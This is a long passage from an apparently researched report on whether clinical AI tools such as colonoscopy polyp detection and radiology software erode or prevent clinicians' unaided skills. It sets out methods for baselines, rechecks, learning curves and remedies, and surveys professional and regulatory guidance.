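A real fall in unaided detection can still have two causes. The endoscopists may have lost the ability to find some of the adenomas they used to find, or they may still be able to find them but search less carefully on days when the software is off, perhaps because those days now feel unusual. Only the first is deskilling as defined here, though a patient with a missed adenoma is no better off in the second case.

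The Polish researchers' explanation leans towards reduced effort. According to Scientific American, they say that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Osmani also wonders whether the doctors had changed their habits rather than lost a skill. The doctors averaged 39 aided colonoscopies each, so if the software was responsible at all, a change in effort or habit seems more likely than lost ability. The study can't confirm this because it lacks data on withdrawal time, the obvious measure of effort.

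Habit falls between the two. An endoscopist who has become used to watching for marks may search less of the picture without meaning to. The eye-tracking study that Levartovsky and Kopylov cite shows shorter eye movements while CADe is on, but it doesn't show that they stay shorter once the software is off. To find out, researchers would have to track the same endoscopists' eyes during unaided work before they start using CADe and again afterwards.

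Several kinds of recheck could help to separate lost skill from lower effort, provided the hospital made the same measurement at baseline.

| Recheck | Likely result if skill has gone | Likely result if effort has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection time on AI-off days | Similar to baseline, or longer | Shorter than baseline |
| An announced test, with ample time and a request for best effort | Below baseline | Close to baseline |
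| An AI-off block of several weeks | Slow recovery with practice, or none | Quick recovery once unaided work is normal again |
| AI-off days with and without a reminder that detection counts | Little difference | Better detection on days with a reminder |

The announced test is probably the most informative, because it measures what clinicians can do when they try. If their routine AI-off rate has dropped by 6 points but their test scores are unchanged, they most likely still have the skill but aren't fully using it. The comparison works only if the test covers the right skill. A set of video clips measures how well an endoscopist recognises polyps on the screen, so someone who has stopped looking behind folds could still get full marks. To assess that part of the task, reviewers could score recordings of whole unaided examinations without knowing whether each was made before or after the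 software was introduced.

Inspection time is easier to collect but also easier to misread. Endoscopists can spend the usual ten minutes while paying less attention, and a busier list can shorten inspections regardless of AI. If inspections are shorter only on days when the AI is off, and the lists are equally full, it is reasonable to conclude that endoscopists are putting in less effort.

Researchers could already study the timing of recovery in Norway. Among experienced endoscopists, the average colonoscopy in the final phase came about four months after the average one with CADe, which would have given either effort or skill time to return. Pedersen and colleagues could plot detection in the final phase procedure by procedure, starting with each endoscopist's first unaided colonoscopy after the software was removed. If detection began low and rose over the first 20 or 30 procedures, there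 had been a temporary loss. Each endoscopist's first 20 procedures, or all of them for the two who did fewer, would total 251 colonoscopies, enough to detect a large dip but not a small one.

Both causes can operate together, since a skill may eventually fade if people stop making the effort to use it. A hospital that finds unchanged test scores after three months should therefore repeat the test later.

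### Evidence from radiology and other fields

Comparable evidence from other specialties is hard to find. Researchers have often measured how radiologists read images with AI advice, including wrong advice, but doing badly when shown a wrong suggestion is over-reliance rather than deskilling. To show deskilling, researchers would have to measure the same radiologists' unaided accuracy before they used the tool and again after months of routine use. No published radiology study seems to have done this with a result as direct as the Polish one, and Budzyń and colleagues say in their reply that few studies in the field use outcomes that matter to patients.

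The evidence they cite from elsewhere is only loosely related. They point to research on pilots as a sign that too much automation weakens manual skills, but the experiment by Casner and colleagues found that manual flying was mostly intact and that performance on thinking tasks had declined much more. Zhou mentions a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had lower brain activity than those who wrote without AI. That activity was measured during the task, and lower activity while using a tool doesn't show that a person will later do worse without it.

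Radiology would be a good place to look for deskilling because a department can hide the AI's output on a random sample of images and, as with silent running, have experts re-read those images to count what the radiologists missed.

Breast screening would need test sets as well. A programme that reads 50,000 mammograms a year and hides the AI on 5% of them would collect 2,500 unaided readings, with only about 20 cancers at a rate of 8 per 1,000. If radiologists' sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, they would miss about two more of those cancers, too few to distinguish from chance. Fractures on emergency X-rays are much more common, so a hospital could measure a change of that size from routine work within a reasonable time.

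## Finding never-skilling in trainees who have no earlier baseline

A trainee who learns with AI from the first day has no earlier unaided skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison can't show what they failed to learn. Suppose a trainee's unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) is 22% after one year with computer-aided detection (CADe) and still 22% after two. Equal rates would suggest that an experienced endoscopist had kept their skill, but a trainee should be improving, so here they may mean that learning has stopped. Even a test before the first aided case can't show how good the trainee would have become without AI, so the assessor needs other people's records or an agreed standard to estimate that.

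### False proficiency

Ke and colleagues suggest in a *Nature Medicine* Perspective that ordinary supervision may miss never-skilling because of what they call false proficiency. *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, a blog post from the medical education company OnlineMedEd, describes this as competence that holds only while AI is present. The post quotes them as saying that such a trainee "logs the hours but bypasses the mental work those hours are meant to provide".

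*Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* says that traditional apprenticeships often judge competence by time or number of procedures. If the supervisor also sees only work done with AI, nothing in the trainee's file looks wrong, and a gap in unaided skill may not show until the trainee is practising independently.

According to Greengrass, Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance which helps beginners can become useless or even disruptive once they have learned the subject. This is a reason to change the amount of help as trainees progress, but it gives little reason to think that AI harms beginners, since guidance helps beginners in that research.

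In an experiment that Greengrass cites, high school students with unrestricted AI did better at mathematics while practising with it, then worse after it was taken away. Nobody has shown the same in clinical training, and Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports that few data exist on any of these risks.

Nan Liu, whose team wrote the Perspective, tells Cottingham that students should show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. *Flight rules for clinical AI* makes a similar suggestion and adds that programmes should monitor competence over the long term. Testing trainees before they use AI would also solve much of the measurement problem by giving each trainee a personal baseline, but it is too late to do this for those who already have the tool.

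### What to compare a trainee with

The cohort reference is usually the easiest comparison to obtain, because the records of earlier trainees may already exist. It is valid only if the two groups would have performed alike without AI. A new simulator course could raise the recent trainees' scores and hide a loss caused by the tool. Fewer cases per trainee could lower their scores. If earlier trainees did 400 colonoscopies in two years and recent ones did 250, a comparison at the end of year two would make the tool look harmful even if it had no effect.

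Comparing trainees after the same number of cases deals with that problem, but it only shows how much they learn per case. A programme also needs to compare them at the end of training, to see how good they are when they qualify.

Small numbers of trainees also make never-skilling hard to detect. Suppose a programme has records for 12 earlier trainees and wants to judge four new ones. If trainees' true ADRs vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the new group's average has to be about 6 points lower than the earlier group's before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, however many colonoscopies each trainee does.

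A concurrent control group that trains without the tool avoids confounding by changes over time, since both groups have the same curriculum and the same kinds of patients. Ideally the programme assigns trainees to the groups at random. The comparison assumes that the control group trains without AI. For CADe, the hospital can ensure this by switching off the software, but for diagnostic reasoning it probably can't. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools. That figure includes academic writing and research, so the share who use AI for clinical decisions may be lower, but a control group of non-users would still be hard to find. Supervisors can also make the groups more alike by teaching the control group habits they picked up from the software.

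The remaining option is a fixed standard that every trainee must meet without AI. It needs no comparison group and protects patients whatever the cause of a poor result. *AI In Dental Education* uses a similar criterion when it defines "never skilled" as progressing through training without competence that is independent of AI. But a fixed standard has to be set at the right level. If it is too low, trainees can pass even when they are much less skilled than they would have been without AI.

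*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with and without CADe. Their unaided adenoma detection rates in colonoscopy were 35.5% and 30.3%. Both groups passed the 25% minimum in the guidelines, so a check against that minimum would have missed the 5-point difference between them.

Many skills have no standard. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, want trainees to learn to write clinical notes themselves before they edit drafts from an AI scribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into a note. They say curricula don't yet share a standard for deciding when a trainee has learned to write notes.

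A failed test also doesn't show that AI was responsible, because some trainees failed before AI arrived. The programme can compare the current failure rate with the rate among earlier trainees. If one in ten used to fail an unaided test and three in ten now do, the programme has reason to investigate, although with ten trainees a year a change of that size could easily be chance.

### Learning curves

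One unaided score can't distinguish a trainee who is learning slowly from one who has stopped. A learning curve can, because it plots unaided performance against the number of cases the trainee has done. A simple version is:

unaided score after n cases = F − (F − S) × (1/2)^(n ÷ h)

S is the starting score, F is the final level the curve approaches, and h is the number of cases needed to close half the remaining gap. A larger h makes the curve less steep. A lower F means that the trainee will never reach the old level through more practice of the same kind.

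In an invented example, two radiology programmes give trainees the same fracture-detection tool from the first day. The trainees periodically take matched tests with and without the tool. Their unaided scores start at 60%, as earlier trainees' scores did.

| X-rays read in training | Aided score, both programmes | Unaided, earlier trainees | Unaided, programme A | Unaided, programme B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
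| 250 | 88% | 75% | 69% | 69% |
| 500 | 89% | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% | 83% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 91% | 90% | 88% | 78% |

The two programmes' aided scores are identical throughout. Their unaided scores are also almost identical for the first 500 X-rays, when both groups are behind the earlier trainees, but then separate. In programme A, h is 500 instead of the earlier trainees' 250, so its trainees need twice as many X-rays to make the same progress but end up nearly as good. In programme B, h is still 250, but F is 78% instead of 90%. Only programme B shows never-skilling in the full sense, though programme A would have the same problem if its trainees qualified after 500 X-rays.

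The example also shows that the sign of false proficiency is a gap between aided and unaided scores that stays large as training continues. A large gap early on isn't enough, because any beginner with a good tool will have one. The gap starts at 19 points in both programmes. It shrinks to 3 in programme A, but only to 13 in programme B, where it can then barely shrink further.

Real curves are much rougher than these. One trainee's score on 100 X-rays has a margin of error of about 8 points, so even programme B's final shortfall would barely show in an individual. An ADR based on 50 unaided colonoscopies has a margin of about 12 points. A programme therefore has to pool trainees to compare ADR curves, and use test sets or a cumulative-sum chart for individuals.

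A curve that pools trainees should follow the same people throughout. If the weakest trainees leave after 500 cases, the average rises even though nobody has improved. In colonoscopy, supervisors also find polyps that the trainee has missed, so the early part of the curve will partly measure the supervisor's performance unless someone records who saw each polyp first.

It helps to count aided and unaided cases separately. If trainees' skill depends on how many cases they have done alone, but hardly at all on how many they have done with the tool, they are learning little from the aided cases.

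### Records to save now

A hospital that is about to introduce a tool, or has only just done so, still has trainees who learned without it. The following records would be difficult or impossible to recreate later:

- Each trainee's unaided results in order, with dates and a running count of cases. Nobody can turn a yearly average back into a learning curve.
- The trainee's own answer before a supervisor corrected it. A radiology department may keep only the final report, which hides what the trainee missed.
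- The mix of patients and the equipment, as for any baseline.
- Inspection times and, where the rules on patient data allow, recordings of whole examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues had no withdrawal time for 38.2% of their colonoscopies, because the reports, photographs and videos didn't contain it.
- Notes that trainees wrote without an AI scribe. Raka and colleagues cite a study in which scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, against 13 minutes for clinicians overall, so much of this practice may disappear quickly.
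- The curriculum, the number of cases that trainees normally did, and any AI they were already using.

The most valuable baseline may be one that no archive contains, which is how current trainees score on a test set before they get the tool. If the hospital keeps the answers private, it can give later trainees the same test at the same stage and compare their scores. Testing trainees from several year groups at once also gives a rough learning curve within weeks, though this assumes that the groups are otherwise alike.

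### What trainee studies have found

Most trials with trainees measure how much the tool helps while it is on. The best-known example in colonoscopy is the 2024 ENDOAID-TRAIN trial, a single-blind randomised trial in endoscopists in training, reported by Lau, Ho and colleagues in *Effect of Real-Time Computer-Aided Polyp Detection System (ENDOAID) on Adenoma Detection*. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, computer-aided detection raised the trainees' adenoma detection rate by 13 percentage points.

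That is a large gain for patients, but it was measured by comparing colonoscopies with and without the software. It doesn't show whether trainees who had learned with CADe would later do better or worse alone, and more trials of this kind couldn't show that either. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis with a search up to May 2026, was also designed to compare aided with standard colonoscopy.

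#### Radiology residents in Brescia

The title of *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the question of never-skilling than its measurements are. Eight Italian radiology residents, four in their first year and four in their third, scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always shown. They asked for the AI's help on 70% of the X-rays where it was optional.

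The residents' errors fell when AI was available, and agreement between them rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with optional help and 0.813 with the scores displayed (1 would be perfect agreement). The lower error rate is better evidence that the tool helped than the higher agreement, because people who copy the same source also agree with one another.

The residents worked without the AI only as one arm of the comparison, not to test what they had learned from using it. The researchers measured "deskilling" by whether residents resisted the AI's larger errors, which they mostly did. In this report's terms, that is a test for over-reliance. A resident could pass it and still learn less over a year of reading with the AI than without it.

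#### Kraków: better unaided detection after training with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues looked back at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists did without AI after qualifying. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies each in training. Three had trained with CADe and three without.

The result was the opposite of never-skilling. The endoscopists who had trained with CADe had a higher ADR and also found sessile lesions in more patients (12.5%, compared with 7.1% for the others). They spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, and the researchers suggest that they had learned to look more carefully because of frequent alerts during training. This is plausible, and it counts against the worry that people who use CADe learn to wait for its marks. But the explanation is hard to check because of the missing withdrawal times, and detection of advanced adenomas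 hardly differed (5.1% and 4.6%).

The 95% interval for the ADR difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on 6,000 colonoscopies, but only six endoscopists performed them, and they weren't randomly assigned to their training. If endoscopists' true ADRs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by this much about one time in five even if the training had no effect. The paper cites research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36% and didn't improve after training, so the three in the CADe group may have been better to begin with.

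The study is still the most direct evidence on colonoscopy trainees, and it does not support the fear that CADe prevents them from learning. The Norwegian trial found no lasting change among its less experienced endoscopists, but it is less relevant because they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the software. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss after AI exposure in only one study, the Polish one, and everyone in it was experienced.

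#### AI that teaches and AI that does the work

Other encouraging results come from AI designed to teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot on an ex vivo model, and some of them could see the path an expert's instruments would take. The researchers switched the guidance off for three assessment sessions. The guided trainees still outperformed the control group in those sessions, and did better on six key measures at the final assessment.

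*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound findings. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points on the final test, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Each group had just four residents, and the result is evidence of learning only if the computer-aided group took the test without the software.

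The amount of practice may also matter. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* contrasts two student trials. Training with AI helped students recognise hip fractures after 100 practice cases, but made no significant difference to chest X-ray reading after 15. The chest X-ray software was also less accurate, so the amount of practice may not fully explain the different results.

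Pooled results are less consistent. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not significantly different for assessment and diagnosis. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found no clear effect of AI procedure assistants on students' practical skills, with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Training periods are usually short, and *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* judged 21 of 36 studies to be at high risk of bias and often reported concerns about their follow-up.

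None of this is evidence about tools that draft a resident's notes or list possible diagnoses. A trainee who is shown where to put the next stitch still has to make it, but one who is given the diagnosis may have very little left to practise. In Cottingham's article, Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati similarly distinguishes AI that substitutes for mental effort from AI that serves as a scaffold and demands it. She also says that the matched comparisons needed to settle the matter haven't been done.

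CADe falls in between, because it points to the polyp but leaves the endoscopist to expose the bowel lining. That might be why the Kraków endoscopists did well. There is no comparable study of AI scribes. Raka and colleagues say no one has measured whether trainees who edit AI drafts still develop the reasoning they used to build by writing notes. They propose regular exercises in which trainees write a full note with the AI off, which would at least supply the missing data.

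### Telling a lost skill from one that never formed

Sometimes nobody knows whether a clinician ever had a skill. A doctor who joins from another hospital may have trained partly with AI and have no earlier records. The relearning test in Greengrass's BRACE framework could help distinguish a lost skill from one never learned. It relies on the prediction that a lost skill will return faster than a new one forms.

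The idea comes from laboratory studies of "savings", a head start in relearning that can remain when people no longer recall or recognise what they learned. Greengrass cites two such studies, from 1978 and 1988, the second using pictures and words. He also relies on a theory that disuse weakens access to a memory more than the memory itself, and on a review of how well people retain basic science knowledge. None of these sources tests whether a doctor who has used AI relearns a diagnosis faster than another doctor learns it for the first time.

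BRACE also predicts that a clinician who is losing the ability to diagnose a condition will first confuse it with similar ones and lean towards the most familiar. But beginners also mix up similar conditions, so this warning sign would be weak evidence of lost skill unless an earlier record showed that the clinician used to tell them apart.

BRACE doesn't give a full procedure for the relearning test. In one possible version, the assessor picks a condition that the doctor has just failed to recognise in several cases without AI, and a second, equally difficult one that the doctor has certainly never studied. The doctor practises recognising each condition on the same number of cases, with feedback and with lookalike conditions mixed in, then takes a new test on each.

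Suppose the doctor scores 20% on both the suspect condition and the new one before practice, then 70% on the suspect condition and 40% on the new one afterwards. The 30-point difference is the savings, and it suggests that the doctor once knew the suspect condition. If both scores were 40% after practice, the doctor probably never learned the suspect condition. Comparing the doctor with another person would be less reliable, because people learn at different speeds and an experienced doctor may learn even an unfamiliar disease quickly by relating it to known ones.

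With ten cases per test, the difference between 7 and 4 correct answers could easily be chance, so the assessor would need many more cases or several conditions. The assessor also can't repeat the test, because the practice it requires teaches the missing skill. An intermediate result may be correct, since someone who half-learned a diagnosis and then forgot it would show only modest savings.

BRACE covers only diagnostic reasoning, so it can't identify an endoscopist who overlooks flat polyps. A similar test with video clips instead of written cases might do so, but researchers would first have to try it on endoscopists whose earlier detection rates they knew.

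## Responding when performance differs from the baseline

Retraining clinicians or switching the tool off as soon as a recheck comes out below the baseline could be a mistake. Retraining achieves little if the drop comes from a change in the patients. Switching off the software in the Polish centres might have made things worse, since endoscopists there still found adenomas slightly more often with it than without it.

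### From a worrying result to a cause

The easiest explanation to check is a data error. The department confirms that the AI was off in the cases it counted as unaided, that it applied the same exclusion rules in both periods, and that no pathology results are missing.

The next step is to check whether the case mix has changed. Suppose 30% of a unit's patients at baseline were under surveillance for earlier polyps, with an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 50%, and the rest had a rate of 20%, making the overall rate 29%. At the recheck, the overall rate is 23%, but surveillance patients make up only 15% of the total. If endoscopists had kept their old rate in each group, the overall rate would have been 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 20, or 24.5%. The change in patients therefore explains 4.5 of the 6 percentage points, which leaves 1.5 to investigate.

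A regression can do this for several characteristics at once. Pedersen and colleagues considered patients' age and sex, the reason for the colonoscopy, bowel preparation, sedation and whether the endoscopist reached the caecum. But a department shouldn't adjust for anything the AI may have changed in its clinicians. If endoscopists who are used to the software now inspect the bowel for six minutes instead of nine, adjusting for inspection time could hide the fall in adenoma detection even though they are still missing adenomas.

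If a gap remains, the department repeats the AI-off measurement on new cases. Suppose the baseline and both rechecks are the same size, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall that matters. When skill hasn't changed, one recheck will show a significant fall about once in 40 times, and two in a row will do so about once in 200. Two in a row would be far rarer if the results were independent, but both rechecks use the same baseline, so a baseline that was too high by chance will make both look bad. Requiring two significant results also means missing about three in ten real falls instead of two in ten. Checking whether the repeat's confidence interval excludes the smallest loss that matters therefore makes more sense. The repeat also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the loss, since the department followed up the first result because it was bad.

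Repeating the measurement can take months. If the first result suggests immediate danger, such as an endoscopist missing large polyps, the department should arrange for a second observer while it investigates.

The department then plots each clinician's change from baseline side by side, which usually hints at whether most people declined a little or a few declined a lot. If most declined, the department compares them with colleagues who don't use the tool. A similar decline among those colleagues suggests that the cause is a change in workload, equipment or patients.

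To check the tool itself, the department can run the current version on the stored baseline cases and compare its output with the original output. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, Elnaeem (2026) advises departments to re-verify automated measurements whenever the software version changes, because manufacturers can alter an algorithm under a plan agreed in advance. According to *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), regulators authorise most medical AI tools as static algorithms, which stay fixed between periodic updates. So if a tool's accuracy drops and its version hasn't changed, the cause is probably a change in its inputs, such as images from a new scanner.

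The table is for results that have passed these checks on data and chance. The causes and actions it lists are suggestions based on the reasoning so far, since nobody has tested the table as a whole.

| Pattern | Likely causes | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Aided up, unaided down | Lost skill that the tool covers, or less effort when it is off | Keep the tool on, give an announced unaided test, and review the plan for outages |
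| Aided and unaided both down | Harder cases, heavier workload or new equipment; otherwise lost skill that the tool doesn't make up for | Compare with clinicians who don't use the tool; add a second reader if patients are at risk |
| Aided down, unaided steady | A new software version, different input images, or clinicians misled by wrong output | Rerun the stored cases; go back to the earlier version or pause the tool if it has got worse |
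| Unaided steady, wrong AI output accepted | Over-reliance, or errors that nobody could have recognised | Review the lost answers, then show clinicians the kinds of error they could have caught |
| Unaided steady, right AI output rejected | Under-reliance, often after too many false alarms | Count the false alarms, and adjust the alert threshold if the supplier allows it |
| One clinician's unaided rate down | Chance, different patients, illness or a real loss | Collect more cases, under the access rules agreed before launch |
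| Trainees' aided work normal, unaided work below the cohort reference | Never-skilling, fewer cases or a changed curriculum | Compare at equal case numbers, then set aside unaided cases with feedback |
| No clear change, but a wide interval | Too few cases | Keep collecting, and don't report that skill has held up |

Telling clinicians to be more careful is probably the weakest response when they accept wrong AI output. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, told a panel that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that relying on people as the main safeguard isn't sustainable (*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Becker's Hospital Review). Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said physicians won't check every summary and citation that AI produces. If they are right, a hospital should also try to remove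 the errors, or ask for careful checking only where a mistake would do serious harm.

Whatever the department does, it should schedule the next AI-off recheck at the same time so that it can tell whether its remedy worked.

### Do the remedies work?

#### Scheduled AI-off sessions

Van de Sande and colleagues, in their letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, recommend deliberate AI-off practice, meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov want periodic AI-off sessions for endoscopists in training. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such sessions preserve skill.

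The Polish data cast some doubt on AI-off days as a remedy. After the software arrived, endoscopists still did 47% of the study's colonoscopies without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it, and one AI-off day a month seems unlikely to do better. The Japanese endoscopists also split their work between rooms with and without the software, and their unaided detection did not fall. AI-off work may have protected their skills, or using the software may not have put those skills at risk.

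Another weakness of ordinary AI-off days is that endoscopists never learn what they missed. Reviewing a recording afterwards with the software's marks switched on would give them at least some of that feedback. A hospital group could test whether regular AI-off sessions help by randomly assigning clinicians to have them or not, then giving everyone the same unaided test a year later.

#### Answering before the AI does

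The headline of ynet's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* ("First interpret it yourselves, then turn to AI") describes this order of work as the new instruction to doctors in Israel. A recent experiment gives this approach some support, although its participants were not clinicians.

In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomised 900 students and early-career workers, recruited through an online research platform, to write an essay in one of three ways. The average age in the analysed sample was about 25. The essay was about either banning private cars from city centres or moving to a four-day week. People in the first group couldn't open the AI until they had submitted their own position and an outline. They then had to record at least one disagreement with the AI and write the final text in their own words. The second group was told to adopt the AI's output with minimal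 changes. The third worked without AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on the other topic without AI, and two raters scored it without knowing the writer's group.

In the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's output directly scored 0.38 points lower on reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than those who had never used it. The effect was small (0.28 standard deviations) but unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002). The group that drafted first did not score below the no-AI group, but the experiment wasn't designed to show that the two were equivalent, so a small loss is still possible.

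The result is evidence that how people use AI affects what they can do immediately afterwards, but, as the paper states, it isn't evidence of deskilling. The no-AI group had just practised writing an essay alone and the direct adopters had not, which might explain the gap. The drafting-first group also had to compare, argue and rewrite, so it's unclear which of these steps helped. Few hospitals would tell doctors to copy an AI's answer with minimal changes, so most clinical work would produce a weaker contrast.

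Liu and colleagues excluded 69 of the 328 people assigned to work without AI because those 69 showed signs of having used it. An unsupervised AI-off test taken at home is therefore a risky baseline, though clinicians may be more scrupulous than these participants.

The better-supported reason for clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's output is that doing so can reduce over-reliance. However, it takes time and may somewhat reduce accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did somewhat better on final diagnoses and next steps. A department could compromise by requiring clinicians to answer first in a random one in ten cases, which would also continue to provide data on reliance.

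#### Delayed access for trainees

Nobody has published a trial that gives some trainees a clinical AI tool from the start and others the same tool a year later. For colonoscopy, the evidence slightly favours early access. The Kraków endoscopists who trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) performed better unaided than those who trained without it, though each group had only three endoscopists. A long delay would also deprive patients of CADe's help when it seems most useful, since in the Norwegian trial it clearly helped only the less experienced endoscopists.

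Delay is easier to defend for tools that write notes or suggest diagnoses, because they can leave trainees much less to practise. For any tool, a short delay has the certain benefit of giving the programme time to record each trainee's own baseline.

#### Targeted practice

The baseline can show which part of a task to practise. For example, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest training modules on serrated polyps. The fall in British readers' recall rate after the optional PERFORMS set is some evidence that such practice changes behaviour, but that comparison had no control group and did not measure skill lost through AI.

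If a department sends its lowest scorers for practice, regression to the mean will make the practice look effective even if it isn't. The department can account for this by randomly assigning half of them to start now and half to start in three months, then testing both groups on new cases just before the second group starts and comparing their scores.

Psychological nudges may be a simpler remedy for over-reliance. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that nudges might restore critical thinking, and cite an experiment in which reminding people that computer-aided detection is fallible helped them to detect cancers. Such reminders take almost no effort, though people may soon stop noticing them.

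### Withholding the tool from patients

Whenever a remedy or recheck turns AI off in real care, some patients go without it so that later patients benefit. How much they give up depends on how well the tool works. In the pooled randomised trials of CADe, the ADR was 8 percentage points higher with the software. At that rate, an AI-off recheck of 817 colonoscopies would leave about 65 patients with an adenoma that the software would have helped to find, although many would be tiny. In the pooled studies of routine practice, the difference was half a percentage point, or about four patients.

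Budzyń and colleagues rely on this uncertainty when they answer the concern that withholding AI might disadvantage patients. Their answer is reasonable when experienced endoscopists perform colonoscopies without AI, since Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain from the software for this group. It doesn't apply to a tool with a proven benefit in an emergency, such as software that speeds up stroke treatment. A hospital would struggle to justify switching that software off to keep its radiologists in practice.

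The hospital is running the AI-off session because it suspects that clinicians' unaided skill has declined. If it is right, patients in that session get worse care than they would have received last year.

The case for AI-off care is strongest when the expected loss is small, the result would change what the hospital does, and no safer method would provide it. Patients should also know about it. Jacob Sosna, who heads imaging at Hadassah in Jerusalem, told ynet that patients in Switzerland must give explicit consent to the use of AI in their care and that patients in France may refuse it. These rules protect patients who don't want AI, but those who expect it and won't get it also deserve an explanation and, ideally, the chance to decline AI-off care.

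Several alternatives avoid the problem, or most of it:

- Test sets, simulators and recorded examinations put no patient at risk, though they are further from real work.
- In radiology, the record-first method gives the patient the benefit of both the unaided reading and the AI, as long as radiologists still take care over their first answers.
- In colonoscopy, a second person could watch the software's marks on a separate screen and speak up before the endoscope leaves that part of the bowel. The unit would record only what the endoscopist found first as unaided. This needs an extra member of staff, and the endoscopist again knows there is a safety net.
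- Outages, and patients who decline AI, produce unaided cases without anyone deciding to withhold anything. Those patients may not be typical, and there may be few of them.

The second-screen method looks especially promising for trainees because a supervisor is often already in the room. The trainee searches without AI help while the patient still has the AI's protection.

### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

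The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy comes closest to asking for a baseline measured without AI. Its AI curriculum recommends monitoring that starts before a tool arrives, which would give a unit its unaided adenoma detection rate but would not test each clinician. Levartovsky and Kopylov say guidelines in this area are based on scarce evidence.

Other societies mostly recommend training. The European transplant society's position paper, by Kourounis and colleagues, covers data quality, ethics, regulation, AI literacy and patient involvement. It recommends that clinicians check that tools have regulatory approval, and it suggests that registries could help detect a decline in a tool's performance after deployment. It includes training for clinicians but no baseline for their performance.

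Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out the British Society of Echocardiography's position in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*. They take deskilling seriously and propose education in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. That should help people supervise software, but it's hard to see how it would maintain their ability to judge a heart scan without AI, and it wouldn't show whether that ability had declined. Elnaeem proposes appraisal of the tool and training before use, verification during use, and documentation and audit afterwards. She also cites a call in the ultrasound literature for training that preserves unaided competence. The first stage of her framework, as she describes it, covers the tool and the training, though a department could easily add an AI-off test.

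In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance. They recommended that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools and train the people who use them, but the guidance again does not include measuring clinicians before deployment. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also emphasises education and planning in its advice on adopting AI.

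The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices on evidence from their manufacturers and does not require a hospital to measure its own staff first. Elnaeem describes the study behind one authorisation, for software that guides people through a heart scan. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. Because the study tested beginners using the software, a hospital cannot use the result to judge how well its own sonographers scan without help.

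The European Union's AI Act goes further on human oversight. It classes most medical AI as high-risk, requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't say how a hospital should establish that competence or require it to measure clinicians before deployment. Still, a clinician who can't recognise a wrong output can hardly oversee the system, so a baseline and regular rechecks would be good evidence that the hospital had met this duty.

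Hospitals have some time to prepare. Kourounis and colleagues give August 2027 as the latest date for the Act to apply to medical devices, but the EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which should include most medical devices.

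The lack of a firm requirement is understandable. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges, there is so far little empirical evidence that AI will cause widespread deskilling. But hospitals that wait for that evidence before recording baselines will make it harder to collect.

### What hospitals say they do

Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Becker's Hospital Review, October) that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. In September, Dyrda (2026) described in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* how Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference in New York that part of his job is to work out which skills clinicians need to retain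 (Tanner).

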